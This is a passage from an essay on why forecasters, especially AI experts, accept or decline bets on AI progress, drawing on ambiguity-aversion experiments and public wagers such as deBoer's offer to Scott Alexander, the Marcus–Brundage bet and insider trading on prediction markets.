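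Trust may not explain the whole difference. A friendly pair did best if one person put 20 balls of a single colour in the urn and the other guessed the colour, and many of the people filling urns tried this. Some bettors probably gave up the known odds because they hoped to coordinate. But more than a fifth of bettors kept to the known odds even when their partner wanted them to win, which fear of an opponent can't explain.

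The experiment also reveals a weakness in Morris's test. Suppose a bettor thinks the urn holds ten black and ten yellow balls. Both options in each choice then have the same chance of winning, so the bettor gives up nothing by taking the known odds. A bet on black, however, would lose if a hostile opponent had foreseen it and put in only yellow balls. A bettor can therefore avoid both unclear bets as a precaution, without imagining different secret information each time. Experimenters can check for this by offering a slightly larger prize on the unclear bet, since a person who is only breaking a tie should then take it.

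Kühberger and Perner had earlier asked people to imagine playing with or against the person who filled a two-colour urn. Dominiak and Duersch say the answers broadly agree with their own results. In both experiments, someone always knew the urn's contents, and the experimenters varied whether that person wanted the bettor to win.

### Experiments in which removing the opponent made no difference

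Chen describes an experiment in which Oechssler and Roomets filled an urn by dropping balls down a sloping board studded with nails. Volunteers had hammered in the nails without knowing what the board was for, so nobody could foresee the mix. Most participants still preferred the known odds, at about the same rate as when a person could have chosen the mix. Chen objects that the experimenters told participants in the instructions that the aim was to make the contents unpredictable, which participants may have taken as a hint to avoid that urn.

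Li, Fairley and Fenneman (2024), in *Does it matter how we produce ambiguity in experiments?*, compared four ways of filling an urn in a study of 233 university students. The experimenter chose the mix for one group, and a randomly selected participant chose it for another. For the third group the mix came from a lottery with stated odds, and for the fourth from numbers found in nature. The students compared bets on their urn with bets that had known chances of winning, which measured how much worse the unclear odds seemed to them. The study found no statistically significant difference between the groups on this measure.

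The groups averaged 58 students, so the comparison could have missed a modest effect of suspicion, but it would probably have detected a reversal as large as Chen's. It therefore seems likely that many of Chen's participants bet on symbols because they thought they could guess other people's choices, and not only because the informed opponent had gone. Suspicion of the experimenter may explain part of the usual preference for known odds, but probably not most of it.

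People may also avoid the unknown urn because they find it hard to think about. A bet on it is like a two-stage lottery, in which chance first sets the mix of colours and then picks the ball. Chen cites work by Halevy showing that people who value two-stage lotteries correctly are mostly indifferent between Ellsberg's urns, while those who avoid the unknown urn usually value such lotteries wrongly. If confusion were the only cause of ambiguity aversion, AI experts, who are used to working with probabilities, should rarely show it.

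Other evidence suggests that education doesn't remove the preference. Chen also cites a 1974 experiment by Slovic and Tversky, in which 80% of participants still made the typical choices in hypothetical problems after hearing about the paradox. RealKM's *The Ellsberg Paradox and the ambiguity and complexity of decision-making* includes an author's summary of work by Chew, Ratchford and Sagi. The summary reports that, to the researchers' surprise, participants who treated the odds as ambiguous tended to be more reflective, educated and analytic than those who assigned a single probability.

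### Information that somebody has and information that nobody has

The information a bettor lacks may be known to someone else or to nobody. Chow and Sarin (2002), in *Known, Unknown, and Unknowable Uncertainties*, compared these cases. People preferred bets with known odds, followed by bets on facts that nobody could yet know, and then bets on facts that someone else knew. For instance, people would pay more to bet on which of two apples had more seeds before anyone had cut the apples open than after someone else had counted the seeds.

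Private information and ambiguity aversion each account for part of this ranking. When someone else counts the seeds, the number stays the same and the bettor learns nothing, so a bettor who then pays less is reacting to the other person's knowledge. But people also preferred known odds to bets on the uncut apples, whose seeds nobody had counted, so fear of a better-informed person can't explain that preference.

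A bet on an AI company's secret test results is like a bet on the cut apples, and a bet on AI in 2045 is closer to a bet on the uncut ones. Chow and Sarin's ranking suggests that an expert would be more reluctant to bet on the secret results than on AI in 2045, but may still prefer betting on a coin to betting on AI in 2045.

Fox, Goedde-Menke and Tannenbaum (2021), in *Ambiguity Aversion and Epistemic Uncertainty*, explain such results by arguing that people dislike betting on what they don't know only to the extent that they think the answer is knowable rather than a matter of chance. To test this, they used an urn with an odd number of balls, say three, each red or black in an unknown mix. A participant can bet on the colour of one ball drawn at random or on which colour is in the majority. Someone with no reason to favour red or black has a 50% chance of winning either bet. But someone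 who picks the minority colour is certain to lose the majority bet, while they can still win the single draw if the urn contains a ball of that colour.

Ambiguity-averse participants preferred the single draw, which is hard to explain with standard theories of ambiguity aversion. The maxmin rule is consistent with this preference only under some assumptions about which mixes people consider possible. Fox and colleagues also found that they could make a bet more or less attractive by describing the uncertainty as chance or as something a person could know. A forecaster might therefore be readier to bet on an AI milestone if the question emphasized accidents of funding and politics than if it seemed to test who understood the technology best.

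### Fear of looking foolish

People may also avoid bets with unclear odds because they expect others to blame a loss on bad judgement, whereas a lost coin toss looks like bad luck. Curley, Yates and Abrams found in 1986 that people avoided ambiguity more when more people were watching. *Causes of ambiguity aversion* (Trautmann, Vieider and Wakker, 2008) tested how much of the preference for known odds depends on this concern about being judged.

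The first bets were hypothetical. Forty-one students chose between a 50% chance of €15 and an unknown chance of €16. They could pick which colour to bet on, and anyone who thought the unknown chance was at least 47% should have preferred it. Among the 22 students who answered anonymously, half chose the known odds. The other 19 had to write down their names and email addresses, and the experimenters warned them that an economist might ask them to explain their choice. Fifteen of them (79%) chose the known odds. Choosing the known odds meant giving up the extra euro, so these students weren't simply indifferent between the bets.

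In the main experiment, 140 people, most of them economics or business students, each won one of two DVDs, *About a Boy* or *Catch Me if You Can*. Most people strongly preferred one film, but others could not easily guess which. Each participant assigned X to one film and O to the other, drew a card from one of two stacks and rolled a die to select one of six symbols on the back, which determined the film they won. Every card in the first stack had three Xs and three Os, while cards in the second could have any mix. Some participants told the experimenter which film they wanted, and others kept it secret. For some, a card from the second stack cost 50 cents less.

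| | Same price | Unclear card 50 cents cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| Experimenter knew which film the person wanted | 65% chose the known odds | 43% |
| Person kept the preference secret | 33% | 17% |

When nobody else could tell whether they had won or lost, participants no longer preferred known odds to unknown odds. Their answers to later questions suggested that secrecy also made it easier to be satisfied with the result. Among those who had kept their preference secret, 40 cared which film they got and had taken a card with unknown odds. Of these, 26 said they had won the film they wanted, compared with about 20 expected by chance. Some may have decided afterwards that they preferred the film they got.

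We can use these figures to estimate a refusal range. On average, participants valued their preferred film €2.19 more than the other. When the experimenter knew their preference, a 50-cent discount made them about equally likely to choose either stack. That discount is worth the same as a 23-percentage-point higher chance of getting the preferred film (0.50/2.19 ≈ 0.23). A typical participant therefore treated the unclear card as if it had a 27% chance of winning instead of 50%. For a bet with unclear odds, this would give a refusal range of about 0.27 to 0.73. The estimate is rough because it combines an average value with choices by different people.

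Besides preventing embarrassment, secrecy kept the experimenter from knowing which result would be bad for the participant, so a suspicious person had less reason to fear rigging. But participants had assigned the symbols themselves in every version, which already made rigging difficult. Fear of judgement therefore seems the better explanation, and Trautmann and colleagues found in another experiment that people who worry more about others' opinions avoided Ellsberg's unknown urn more.

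An AI forecaster's dislike of unclear odds and concern for reputation may not be separate reasons for refusing to bet. If the forecaster refuses a bet publicly but would accept it anonymously, unclear odds alone can't explain the refusal, because the odds are just as unclear in private.

### People like betting on what they know

AI experts know more than most people about the subject of the bet. Heath and Tversky showed in 1991 that such knowledge can reverse the usual preference for known odds. In one experiment, which Fox and colleagues describe, students predicted the winners of football games and said how confident they were. They then chose between two bets with the same chance of winning. For example, a student who was 70% sure that a team would win could bet on that team or draw a chip from an urn in which 70 of the 100 chips were winners.

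Students who thought they knew a lot about football but little about politics preferred betting on their football predictions to betting on the urn. When the question was which candidate would win particular states in the 1988 presidential election, they preferred the urn. Students who knew more about politics had the opposite preferences. The odds of a football game are no clearer than those of an election, so a dislike of unclear probabilities can't fully explain these choices. Heath and Tversky suggested that people also care about credit and blame, since they can take credit for winning a bet on a familiar subject but look foolish if they bet on an unfamiliar one and lose.

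This makes the AI expert's refusals more surprising. An expert who gives a milestone a 30% chance thinks there is a 70% chance that AI will miss it. If experts behaved like the football fans, they would rather bet against the milestone than draw from an urn in which 70% of the chips win. The stranger who offers to buy tickets at 0.35 is offering such a bet on favourable terms. An expert who would take an equally good bet on an urn but refuses the stranger must be reacting to something other than the odds, such as what the stranger might know or doubts about their own knowledge.

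Feeling competent may also help explain Chen's results. Fox and colleagues' theory implies that people who feel ignorant should especially dislike betting on which symbol most others have chosen, because the answer is a fact that involves no luck. Most of Chen's participants preferred this bet to a coin toss. They may have felt they understood other people's tastes well enough to guess, much as the football fans trusted their own predictions.

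It is harder to feel competent about AI than about football, because fans see the results of many games in a season and nobody has seen the outcome of a forecast for 2045. Ert and Trautmann (2014), in *Sampling Experience Reverses Preferences for Ambiguity*, found that people who can first sample the outcomes of a bet come to prefer unclear odds to known ones. AI forecasters get some similar practice from questions that settle within months, such as how well the next model will score on a test. Heath and Tversky's result should therefore apply best to experts' bets on near-term questions.

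### People feel less expert beside someone better informed

Fox and Tversky found in 1995 that people's dislike of unclear odds depends heavily on comparison. People who valued a bet with known odds and a bet with unclear odds side by side clearly preferred the known odds. When separate groups each valued only one of the bets, the difference shrank or disappeared. Fox and Tversky concluded that people feel ignorant mainly when they compare a question with one they understand better, or themselves with someone who knows more.

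This could explain how an expert can publish a forecast confidently and then refuse to bet on it. An expert answering a survey gives a probability without being reminded of anyone who knows more. When a critic proposes a bet, the expert has to compare themselves with the critic and perhaps with people who work at AI companies. The expert may then feel ignorant about a question that seemed manageable before, although the evidence has not changed. They can still think the milestone is 30% likely but be less willing to bet on that estimate.

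This kind of refusal and fear of private information look alike from the outside, but they can be distinguished by telling the expert about informed people who can't bet. Suppose a third person tells the expert that employees at an AI company have seen relevant results, and that the company bars them from betting or sharing what they know. This should not bother an expert who worries only about losing to a better-informed counterparty, but it may make an expert who dislikes feeling ignorant less willing to bet.

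Ellsberg's design puts the two urns side by side, the condition in which Fox and Tversky found the strongest preference for known odds. A bet on AI usually comes without a coin or a known urn to compare it with. Ambiguity aversion might therefore be weaker in practice than the 59% figure from the laboratory suggests, unless the counterparty provides such a comparison.

Arlo-Costa and Helzner (2005) doubt this explanation. In *Comparative Ignorance and the Ellsberg Phenomenon*, they argue that their experiments favour an account closer to Ellsberg's, in which people respond to the quality of the information itself. Chen raises a different problem with experiments that use real events. Fox and Tversky, for example, offered bets on the future temperature in a familiar city and in an unfamiliar one with a similar climate. An experimenter can look up the weather records before offering such a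 bet, so participants may have suspected that they were betting against someone better informed.

### Bets against people who do know more

Other experimenters have given the opponent a real advantage. In *Neural Systems Responding to Degrees of Uncertainty in Human Decision-Making*, Hsu, Bhatt and colleagues (2005) had people choose between a sure payment and a bet on whether a card from a deck would be red or black. In one part, the opponent looked at a few cards from the deck before picking a colour. If the participant and the opponent picked the same colour, the bet was off and each received the sure payment. If they picked different colours, the person whose colour came up won.

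Adverse selection makes this a poor bet. Suppose the opponent sees three cards from a large deck in which every mix of colours is equally likely. If the player picks red, the bet goes ahead only when the opponent picks black, which means at least two of the three cards were black. If all three were black, the next card has a 1/5 chance of being red, and if two were black, it has a 2/5 chance. These two cases are equally likely, so the player wins 30% of the time when the bet goes ahead, compared with 50% if the opponent had seen no cards. For a $10 prize, a player who ignored the opponent's advantage would value the bet at $5 when it was worth $3.

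Hsu and colleagues also scanned the participants' brains. The amygdala and the orbitofrontal cortex were more active when the odds were unclear than when they were known. This happened in bets on unknown decks, on unfamiliar facts and against informed opponents. If Morris is right that people react to an unknown urn as if someone were trying to exploit them, we would expect some overlap between the responses to unknown decks and to informed opponents. However, only 13 people completed the part with informed opponents. The researchers also excluded brain areas whose response differed between the three kinds of bet, so their method favoured finding a common pattern.

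Many people miss the danger when working it out takes several steps. Sonsino and colleagues designed a betting game in which a chain of reasoning like Ann and Ben's leads both players to refuse, but many participants bet anyway. Students in Carrillo and Palfrey's experiment also traded when they should have refused. Brocas and colleagues studied a similar game on a computer that hid the possible payments until a player moved the mouse over them. Players often didn't look at the payments they needed to see to work out what the other side's acceptance meant.

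These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that people bring a habit of caution into the laboratory. Participants with Ellsberg's urns seem to fear an experimenter who can't easily exploit them, yet players in the betting games accept bets from opponents who can. One explanation is that people notice an informed person more readily than they infer that one exists. Participants can easily see that somebody filled the urn, but players in the betting games have to infer what an opponent knows from the opponent's willingness to bet, which requires thinking about when the opponent would have refused.

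If that is right, fear of private information should best explain refusals of offers from people with an obvious advantage, such as employees of leading AI companies. An expert will easily see the danger in such an offer, but may overlook that an anonymous stranger's willingness to bet could also reflect private information, since the stranger could be an employee too. Refusals of offers from people with no obvious advantage therefore need another explanation more often than Morris's model suggests.

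A defender of the private-information explanation can reply that experts, unlike students in a short experiment, may have learned from losing bets or watching colleagues lose them. But Carrillo and Palfrey's students showed little sign of learning, and people who bet on AI usually see fewer results and wait longer for them, because a single bet can take years to settle. They might still learn from other people's losses or from advice never to bet against an insider, neither of which the students had. The reply is most convincing for forecasters who also trade regularly or play poker, since they see the results of many bets against better-informed opponents.

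## Public bets on AI, accepted and declined

People have argued publicly over bets on AI for years, and some who declined an offer explained why. We should check whether the offer was a bad deal by the refuser's own published numbers before attributing the refusal to fear of a better-informed opponent or dislike of unclear odds.

### $5,000 on a normal economy

In *I'm Offering Scott Alexander a Wager About AI's Effects* (February 2026), the writer Fredrik deBoer offered to bet Scott Alexander $5,000 that AI would not seriously disrupt the economy before 14 February 2029. Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, had helped to write *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI transforms the world within a few years.

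deBoer defined a normal economy by 17 conditions, listed in full in Manifold's *Would Freddie deBoer win his proposed bet with Scott Alexander?*, a question on a prediction market that uses play money. US unemployment must be no higher than 18%. National output, after inflation, must be no more than 30% below or 35% above its level in February 2026. Employment in professional and business services must not fall by more than 35%, and no occupational category in the official statistics may lose half its jobs. If any one of the 17 conditions fails, for any reason, deBoer loses.

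Alexander replied that his median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI) was the early 2030s and that such large economic effects might take a few more years. "If you want to make the same bet for 2036, I'm game," he wrote, as quoted in the Substack post *People are now making wagers on when the Singularity will kick off*.

Four months later, Alexander published forecasts in *My AI Opinions* that let readers check this reason. He defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He also expects a delay between AI being able to do those jobs and AI doing half of them. He gives a 25% chance that the delay lasts less than three years and a 50% chance that it lasts less than ten.

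Linear interpolation between Alexander's dates gives about a 29% chance of AGI by February 2029. Even if AGI arrived by then, it would have less than three years to spread before deBoer's deadline, and Alexander gives adoption that fast at most a 25% chance. If the timing of AGI and the speed of adoption are independent, the chance that AI is doing half of all knowledge work by the deadline is at most 0.29 × 0.25, or about 7%. They may not be independent because, as Alexander suggests, AI that arrives early might also organise its own adoption. The chance still can't exceed the 25% he gives for adoption that fast.

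A smaller upheaval could also break one of deBoer's conditions, so Alexander's chance of winning was higher than this. In a February 2026 copy of the Manifold question, traders gave deBoer a 61% chance of winning. The economist Arnold Kling gave him about 60% in *AI and the Economy*. Because the stakes were equal, Alexander could expect to profit on average only if deBoer's chance was below 50%.

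| Estimate | Chance that deBoer loses | Average result for Alexander of a $5,000 bet |
|---|---|---|
| Alexander's timelines, speed of arrival and spread independent | 7% | −$4,300 |
| Alexander's timelines, highest possible figure | 25% | −$2,500 |
| Manifold traders | 39% | −$1,100 |
| Kling | 40% | −$1,000 |

The first two rows include only the chance that AI does half of all knowledge work. But nothing in the table gives Alexander a reason to accept the bet. The bad odds are enough to explain why he didn't, without private information or ambiguity aversion.

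How bad the bet was depended on what counted as an occupational category. On a companion Manifold question, *Will the US economy still be normal*, traders gave most of the conditions around a 90% chance of holding, but gave the one about occupational categories only 71%. Taken together, the two questions imply that deBoer would lose in 39 cases out of 100, and that this condition would fail in 29 of those. Kling thought deBoer had been rash to include it, since some tiny category might shrink from 200,000 jobs to 100,000. The official statistics have 23 major groups of occupations, which are unlikely to halve in three years, and many narrow ones, such as interpreters and translators. If the two men had agreed to count only major groups, and that had made the condition certain to hold, deBoer's chance of winning would have risen to about 86% (0.61/0.71).

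Events other than AI progress could also affect the bet's outcome. In a comment under Kling's post, deBoer said he had found it hard to set thresholds that a catastrophe unrelated to AI wouldn't break. Unemployment had reached 15% only a few years earlier for reasons unrelated to AI.

### What a counter-offer reveals

If Alexander had simply said no, readers would have learned at most that he thought deBoer more likely to win than lose. By proposing 2036, he also showed that he was willing to bet publicly on AI against deBoer, so he probably didn't object to gambling in general or want to avoid the nuisance.

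Alexander's request to move the date from 2029 to 2036 also counts against two other explanations, dislike of unclear odds and dislike of tying up money, since both should make people more reluctant to bet on the later date. Fear of private information weakens as the date gets further away, so it could in principle explain his request, but he had little reason to suspect deBoer of inside knowledge. DeBoer's whole argument was that people should judge AI by what it can publicly do now.

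deBoer took the counter-offer as a retreat. According to TBPN Digest's *Writer Fredrik deBoer bets against AI economic apocalypse* (2026), a summary of an interview he gave on 18 February, he called it a motte-and-bailey, which means making an extravagant claim and falling back on a modest one when challenged. The extravagant claim he had in mind was that half of all jobs would disappear within a couple of years, which he attributed to Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. Alexander had not said that. In a note to his June post he points out that when *AI 2027* appeared, he gave only about a 20% chance to events moving as fast as they do in it.

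Alexander's counter-offer was consistent with what he was saying before the challenge, so it doesn't look like an evasion. There is also little sign that deBoer's offer changed his mind. His median was the "early 2030s" in February and 2034 in June, a small shift at most, and he didn't connect it with deBoer.

Moving the date to 2036 with the same thresholds would have made deBoer more likely to lose, however. For output to grow by 35% in three years, the economy must expand by more than 10% a year, which would be astonishing. Over ten years, it needs to grow by just over 3% a year. Another of deBoer's conditions is that the S&P 500 share index must not rise by more than 225%, and it had risen by more than that in the decade before the offer. He could therefore have lost in 2036 because of a good decade for shares. He had as good a reason to turn down Alexander's terms as Alexander had to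 turn down his, and they had not agreed on terms by the time of the interview.

Alexander may have needed those looser thresholds. Applying the same straight-line method to his June figures gives about a 20% chance that AI will be doing half of all knowledge work by February 2036, or about a third if the earliest AGI would always spread fastest. In his most likely scenario, AI automates half of all jobs in the late 2030s, after his proposed date. Given those numbers, an even bet on 2036 makes sense only if much less automation would break one of the conditions. Kling thought it would, since he expected many or all of deBoer's benchmarks to be broken within six or eight years.

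The terms someone proposes are also a poor guide to their best guess, because people start with terms that leave them a margin. Someone who expects 30% growth would still rather bet on 10%, just as someone who values a house at $300,000 would rather pay $250,000. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a critic attacked a writer who had forecast an enormous increase in AI research capacity within ten years, but would bet only that US output would grow by 10% in a single year at some point in the next 15. The critic concluded that the writer was wildly risk-averse, was insincere or had left out important qualifications, but the writer may just have wanted a margin.

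Turning a long-term forecast into a short-term bet raises a similar problem. In a discussion of Alexander's June figures, one proposal was to bet that employment in knowledge work would fall by 5% by the end of 2027, because losing half of all jobs over ten years averages 5% a year. But losses would probably start slowly and speed up, so someone who believed the ten-year forecast could rightly refuse the 2027 bet. A fall of 10% by 2030 seemed a fairer test.

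### Offers that Elon Musk ignored

The psychologist Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of current AI, has twice challenged Elon Musk. In 2022 Musk wrote on Twitter that he would be surprised if AGI had not arrived by 2029. Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) offered to bet against this forecast in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong*. Musk did not accept, and 2029 is still three years away.

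In 2024 Musk told an interviewer that AI would be smarter than any one human "probably around the end of next year". In *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI*, Marcus offered to bet $1 million that this would not happen by the end of 2025, and an investor, Damion Hankejh, raised the offer to $10 million. According to Marcus's *Superhuman AGI is not nigh*, the *Wall Street Journal* asked Musk's staff about the bet and got no answer. The deadline passed without any AI that was plainly better than the smartest people at everything, so Musk would probably have lost.

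Marcus admitted that in Musk's place he would not have taken the bet either, because the prediction was almost certain to be untrue. This is the disbelief explanation, and it may be right. But the odds were also unattractive given how Musk worded his prediction. If his best guess was around the end of 2025, he thought AI was about equally likely to arrive before or after that date, so an even bet on that deadline would have offered him no average gain even if he believed his prediction.

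The size of the stake doesn't help us choose between these explanations. Musk was worth roughly $200 billion, so $10 million was to him what $5 is to someone with $100,000, too little to persuade anyone who doesn't want the publicity. He may not even have considered the offer. Traders in a prediction market set up by one of Marcus's readers put the chance that Musk would not accept at 93%, and Marcus agreed with them. Since Marcus expected Musk to ignore the offer, it was mainly a way of making a point in public. deBoer was open about this too, writing that betting was the only way to get anyone to take scepticism seriously.

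### Bets that went ahead

Marcus did find an opponent in Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Marcus and Brundage set out the terms in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* If AI can do at least eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. If not, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses. A panel of judges will decide, and the bet still has a year to run.

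Brundage gains on average only if he puts the chance of success above 10/11, or 91%. In a January 2025 copy of Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, forecasters gave him only 17%, and at that probability the bet would lose him about $16,000 on average. Someone who judged bets by their worst reasonable probability would have accepted only if even that was above 91%, so uncertainty about the probability did not deter Brundage. The charity clause complicates this inference, though, because losing $20,000 to a good cause hurts less than losing it to Marcus. According to an update to the announcement, the odds reflect Brundage's strong confidence and the bet tests views he had already stated, which suggests that he was also paying to show he meant them.

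Marcus accepted a bet from someone who had recently worked inside a leading AI company. A former insider who offers ten-to-one odds may well have private information. But at those odds, Marcus could raise his estimate of AI's chances to anything below 91% and still expect to gain. As in the theory, good enough odds can outweigh the suspicion that the other side knows more.

Alexander has also bet on AI, which is further evidence that he had no general objection to deBoer's offer. In 2022 he bet a reader called Vitor $100 that by June 2025 an image generator could follow complicated instructions, such as drawing a woman in a library with a raven on her shoulder and a key in the raven's mouth. It had to get three out of five such scenes exactly right, with ten attempts at each. Three months later, Alexander announced that he had won. Although the bet had written instructions and a named judge,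 readers objected to how he had judged the pictures, and he withdrew the claim. He won in 2025, with a newer OpenAI model.

In *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines* (April 2022), Barnett and Besiroglu offered to bet against anyone who expected AGI soon. They listed tasks that AI would have to do and specified how to check each one. One task was to unload a dishwasher without breaking anything, taking no more than 20% longer than a person. Because a distant payoff gives weak incentives, they also offered to replace one long bet with a series of two-year contracts. Someone accepted the bet, and under the version described in Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, Barnett and Besiroglu would win if AI managed no more than one of the tasks by the end of 2025.

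On a plain reading, they lost. By then AI had achieved two items on their list: it had mastered a standard set of competition mathematics questions and reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. A stubborn bettor could still have disputed the loss, because the olympiad item referred to the IMO Grand Challenge, a contest with its own rules.

One person who was willing to take a version of the bet for 2030 asked that it be cancelled if the major AI companies deliberately slowed down. This raised the question of whether OpenAI had already done so by testing GPT-4 for months before releasing it. The person asked for this condition, rather than a different date or different odds, because they thought AI would progress quickly if companies allowed it and did not want to lose because of a political decision.

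Someone who expects AI to have extreme effects, but doesn't know whether they will be good or bad, can sometimes bet on both possibilities at once. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suspects that AI will change the world economy dramatically but hasn't decided in which direction. Caplan doubts that it will do anything dramatic soon. They spent about a month wording a $5,000 bet, which Karnofsky wins if either extreme occurs by the end of 2044.

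Those who doubt AI's commercial prospects have bet as well. In *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, Remmelt Ellen staked $5,000 against Marcus Abramovitch's $25,000 on a crash by the end of 2026, a good bet for Ellen if he gave a crash more than about a 17% chance. The terms require at least two of three things:

- annual revenue below $1.6 billion at OpenAI in 2025 or 2026
- annual revenue below $400 million at Anthropic in either year
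- a quarter in which the chipmaker Nvidia's data-centre revenue is below $8.5 billion

Abramovitch has in effect won. Anthropic took in $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 alone and $17 billion in the same quarter of 2026 (*Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...*, Fortune, November 2026). OpenAI's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $10 billion, almost three times what it was a year earlier (*OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, The Next Web, November 2026). Neither company can now meet its condition for either year, so at most one of the three conditions can still be met.

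### "You pick"

deBoer and Marcus each named a date, a sum and a side, so a bad price could explain a refusal. It can't explain why someone fails to bet when the other person will bet on almost anything.

In 2021 the AI researcher Paul Christiano made Yudkowsky an offer of that kind. Christiano expected AI to improve fairly steadily, so that people could forecast the next few years by extending current trends. Yudkowsky expected sharper breaks and kept saying that reality surprises people who reason as Christiano does. Christiano found this frustrating and offered to bet on any subject Yudkowsky chose. They searched for a long time without finding one.

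Christiano thought they got stuck because Yudkowsky would not give probabilities for measurable quantities, which left him nothing to compare with his own. Yudkowsky thought the path of AI development was much harder to predict than its outcome. He was confident about where AI would end up but had no definite opinion about next year's test scores. This is close to Bewley's account of inertia, and it is the best evidence from the public cases that unclear probabilities keep informed people from betting on AI.

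This may be only part of the explanation. Christiano allowed that he and Yudkowsky might agree about the near future, which would leave them nothing to bet on. He said that if so, Yudkowsky should not come back in five years and claim that events had proved him right. Yudkowsky's silence on measurable quantities could come from either cause, and an observer can't easily tell which.

Christiano and Yudkowsky eventually both gave a probability that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano revised his first guesses after looking up past problems and medal-winning scores, and put the chance below 8%. Yudkowsky put it at 16% or more. Both would therefore have accepted a bet on a contract paying $1 if an AI won gold, at any price from 8 to 16 cents. In July 2025, systems built by OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems,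 enough for gold. Because Yudkowsky had given this result at least twice the probability that Christiano had, it favours his view, but it is fairly weak evidence about their wider disagreement over how AI will develop.

Vasco Grilo, who writes on the Effective Altruism Forum, has a similar open offer to bet up to $10,000 against short AI timelines or what people think they imply. He asks his critics to suggest terms that would be good for both sides, allowing for what he could earn by investing the money and for the loans they could take out instead. Although he issued the challenge, Grilo turned down one suggested bet, on how a leading AI company would respond to an offer of technical help from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a safety organisation. He thought it so unlikely that a company would ever want such help that the bet would almost never pay out to anyone.

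People accept bets, as well as decline them, for reasons unrelated to the odds. Grilo has found opponents, and *I bet superforecaster David Manheim 2 kUSD* describes his $2,000 bet with Manheim, who earned the title of superforecaster through his record in forecasting tournaments. A reader complained that people who think betting is virtuous become so eager to bet that they accept odds at which they expect to gain almost nothing. The reader argued that such bets reveal less about belief than bets in which each side has held out for a clear advantage. Another reader agreed, and pointed out that Grilo was offering two-to-one odds for 2029 in the same discussion. One participant defended betting partly as insurance, because money would be worth more to them if they turned out to be right.

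### Refusals that nobody sees

None of the people who explained a refusal in these cases said they feared that the other side knew more. Alexander objected to the date and Yudkowsky to the kind of question. One LessWrong user with long timelines felt that such a bet would be unfair to the other side. The user thought that if AGI did arrive soon, it would probably kill everyone, so the user would never have to pay after losing.

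That is weak evidence against the private-information explanation. Most of these bets were between commentators who argue from public evidence, and they have the least reason to suspect each other of having private information. It is also easier to write "the date is too early" than "I think you may know something I don't", especially for someone with a reputation as an expert.

Suppose 100 experts each decline a private offer, 50 because of the price and 50 because the odds seem too unclear. An expert who dislikes the price can easily reply with a better one, so perhaps half of them do so in public. An expert who has no settled probability has little to say, so perhaps one in ten explains publicly. Readers then see 25 refusals about price and five about unclear odds, but not the 70 experts who said nothing. They would conclude that price accounts for 83% of refusals, when the true figure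 is 50%. These numbers are invented, but the same bias probably affects the real record, in which bad prices and counter-offers are prominent. We know about Musk's silence only because he is famous and Marcus publicised it.

The people who make offers are also unusual. The same few people, including Caplan, Marcus and Grilo, keep making them. Colbourn, who took Caplan's prepaid bet on human extinction, had already taken a larger one from Grilo. In the discussion of *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 kEUR that AI will not kill us*, Colbourn said that he had offered to bet up to $250,000 and could sell a rental house if he lost. He wanted a sum big enough to attract attention. He either has an unusually narrow refusal range or values the publicity more than the money, so the terms he accepts are a poor guide to what a typical AI researcher would accept.

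Most of the challengers here are also sceptics, and most of the people they challenge expect rapid change, so the record shows more about why believers in short timelines refuse bets than about why sceptics do. Bets also leave less of a public record than arguments. A reader of deBoer's post mentioned having made a similar bet on economic growth with the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, when it was still accepting them. Without that comment, an outsider who read only Alexander's reply might have concluded that nobody connected with the scenario would bet money on it.

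## Bets by AI company insiders

A trader on an anonymous prediction market, unlike a commentator who accepts a public bet, might work for the company that the question is about. Polymarket, a large prediction market that uses cryptocurrency, offers bets on questions such as when OpenAI will release its next model, which some OpenAI employees know in advance. How often employees bet on such knowledge is hard to measure because those who do have good reason to hide it.

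### One dismissal and one prosecution

In one case, the employer has confirmed the insider trading. Wired reported in February 2026 that OpenAI had fired an employee for using confidential company information on prediction markets, including Polymarket. Fidji Simo, the company's head of applications, had told staff about the firing in an internal message, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*, which quotes the report. OpenAI did not name the employee or disclose the trades, so outsiders don't know what the bets were about or how much they made. No court has examined the evidence, but a company has little reason to invent an embarrassing offence by its own staff.

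In May 2026, US prosecutors charged Michele Spagnuolo, a Google software engineer living in Switzerland, with commodities fraud, wire fraud and money laundering. In *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleges that he looked up confidential search data in an internal tool with a "Google Confidential" banner, then bet on the rankings that Google was about to publish for 2025. He allegedly risked about $2.75 million over seven weeks and made about $1.2 million.

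The rankings had nothing to do with AI, but the case shows how much an outsider can lose by betting against an insider. Fortune (2026), citing the complaint, reported that the trader bet against one candidate for most-searched person when the market odds were about 85%, and bet on the singer D4vd when the odds were near zero. An outsider who thought the first candidate had a 90% chance would have expected to gain 5 cents on each 85-cent ticket, but would have lost the full 85 cents.

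Even with the inside data, he first bet on the wrong artist, the rapper Kendrick Lamar, and switched when later data put D4vd ahead, according to Associated Press' *Google employee charged with using confidential search data to make $1.2 million* (2026). In September his lawyers asked the court to dismiss the charges. Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026) reports that they did not outright deny that he had profited from internal information, but argued that US commodities law doesn't cover his bets.

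### Suspicious wallets

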